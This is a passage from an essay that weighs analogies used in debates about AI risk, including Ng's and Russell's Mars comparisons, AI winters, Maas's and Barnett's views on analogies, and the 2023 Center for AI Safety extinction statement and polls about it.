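An overcrowded Mars is imaginary, like the alien fleet, so it can't show that dangerous AI is far away. Ng had to believe that already to find the comparison apt. The comparison also includes the assumption that early work would be useless. That may have been reasonable in 2015, when there were no AI agents to study, but it needed its own argument. Overpopulation would also develop slowly, leaving the settlers decades to respond, and people who worry about AI doubt that it would leave us that much time.

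Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This improves on Ng's version in one important respect, because companies are deliberately trying to build human-level AI, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. A colony without air would be in danger as soon as it landed, so the reply works well against the claim that people needn't think about a project's dangers until it has succeeded.

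Russell's comparison also has faults by the standard that Ng fails. It is just as imaginary, and he chose it to suit his conclusion. It likens advanced AI, which may or may not be deadly by default, to Mars, where people certainly can't breathe. Engineers also know roughly what a life-support system has to do, so the comparison makes the remedy look much clearer than it is for AI. It is an effective reply to Ng, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

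The saying that human-level AI is "always twenty years away" has some truth in it, since about a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected put it roughly twenty years away. But forecasters' habit of predicting twenty years isn't evidence that AI is distant. The saying also doesn't fit the best modern series, the ESPAI surveys, in which the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18.

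Funding for AI and interest in it collapsed in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after researchers had promised too much. People sometimes cite these "AI winters" as a reason to expect that the current boom will also come to nothing. Two winters in seven decades suggest something like a 30% chance of another beginning in the next ten years. If a winter delays human-level AI by a decade, that chance adds an average of three years to the forecast. The delay is worth including, but it doesn't justify changing a forecast of 2042 to never. People who cite only the winters also leave out that research picked up again after both.

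### Should people use AI risk analogies at all?

Analogies for AI are extremely common. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, surveyed 55 of them in *AI is Like…* (2023). Some describe what AI is or how it works, while others describe how people relate to it, how they use it or how it affects society. He argues that the choice of analogy influences each stage of policy, from which research people fund to how judges apply old laws to new machines. People who think of AI as a weapon will naturally consider export controls, while those who think of it as electricity will consider how to get it to everybody. Maas warns against using analogies carelessly, but he doesn't suggest giving them up. Lawyers could hardly give them up, since much of their work is arguing that a new case is like an old one.

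Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, is more hostile to analogies. In his 2024 forum post *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies*, he accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea, but he objects that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments and often intend them as arguments. He says this gives the impression that somebody has a credible, specific model of how future AI will behave, when nobody has one.

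If a pessimist says that advanced AI will be like an alien species, an optimist can reply that it will be like a golden retriever, which people have bred over many generations to be friendly and obedient. Both comparisons have some merit. To choose between them, we would have to ask how training shapes a system's goals and whether the effects last as the system becomes more capable, and neither comparison helps us answer those questions.

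Defenders of the alien argument can reply that it is meant to test whether someone who dismisses anything fifty years away is being consistent, not to supply a probability. Philosophers often use invented cases in the same way, without treating them as forecasts.

The defence is logically sound but narrow. The person being tested can reply that her rule applied only to *uncertain* events, so the aliens, who are certain to come, don't contradict it. The speaker then needs a new story or, better, evidence about AI. Audiences may also take away more than the speaker intended. In the 2015 crime data, people who couldn't remember whether they had read "beast" or "virus" were influenced about as much as those who could, so a speaker can't rely on listeners to notice the comparison and set it aside.

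Barnett's position therefore seems too strict when someone uses an analogy to reply to a stated principle, but about right for most other uses. The experiments suggest that a stray metaphor usually does little harm. An analogy does more damage when people still treat it as their main evidence once they are discussing dates and policies.

### A short check

Five steps catch most of these problems:

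1. Write down what the comparison is supposed to establish: a date, a danger, a priority or a remedy.
2. Find out whether the other case ever happened, and how often.
3. List the features that make it relevant, then look for a case that shares them and ended differently.
4. Trace which experts and polls were influenced by the comparison, and count them together with it.
5. Delete the comparison and see what still needs evidence.

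In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that makes a good test. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement is about priority and gives no date or probability, so quoting it in support of a short timeline misuses it. Both of the other dangers it mentions are real. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and the United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945. But neither has come close to causing extinction, so they provide no base rate for that outcome.

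AI, pandemics and nuclear war could each kill people in many countries at once, and prevention has to start beforehand. Around 2000, some technologists had a similar fear about self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has built. Although that case doesn't show that the fear about AI is wrong, comparing AI only with pandemics and nuclear war leaves out feared dangers that never materialized.

Polls on the statement are likely to cause double counting. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, two months after its publication. Some had probably heard about the signatories, and all read the comparison in the question, so their agreement adds little to the experts'. Agreement also depends on who is asked, since only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in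 2024.

Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war doesn't show that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Supporters of that claim still have to argue that the risk is large enough and that some available measure would reduce it. Vaccines and arms treaties don't provide such a measure, because a vaccine has no obvious counterpart for AI, and inspectors can find a missile silo more easily than a copied computer file.
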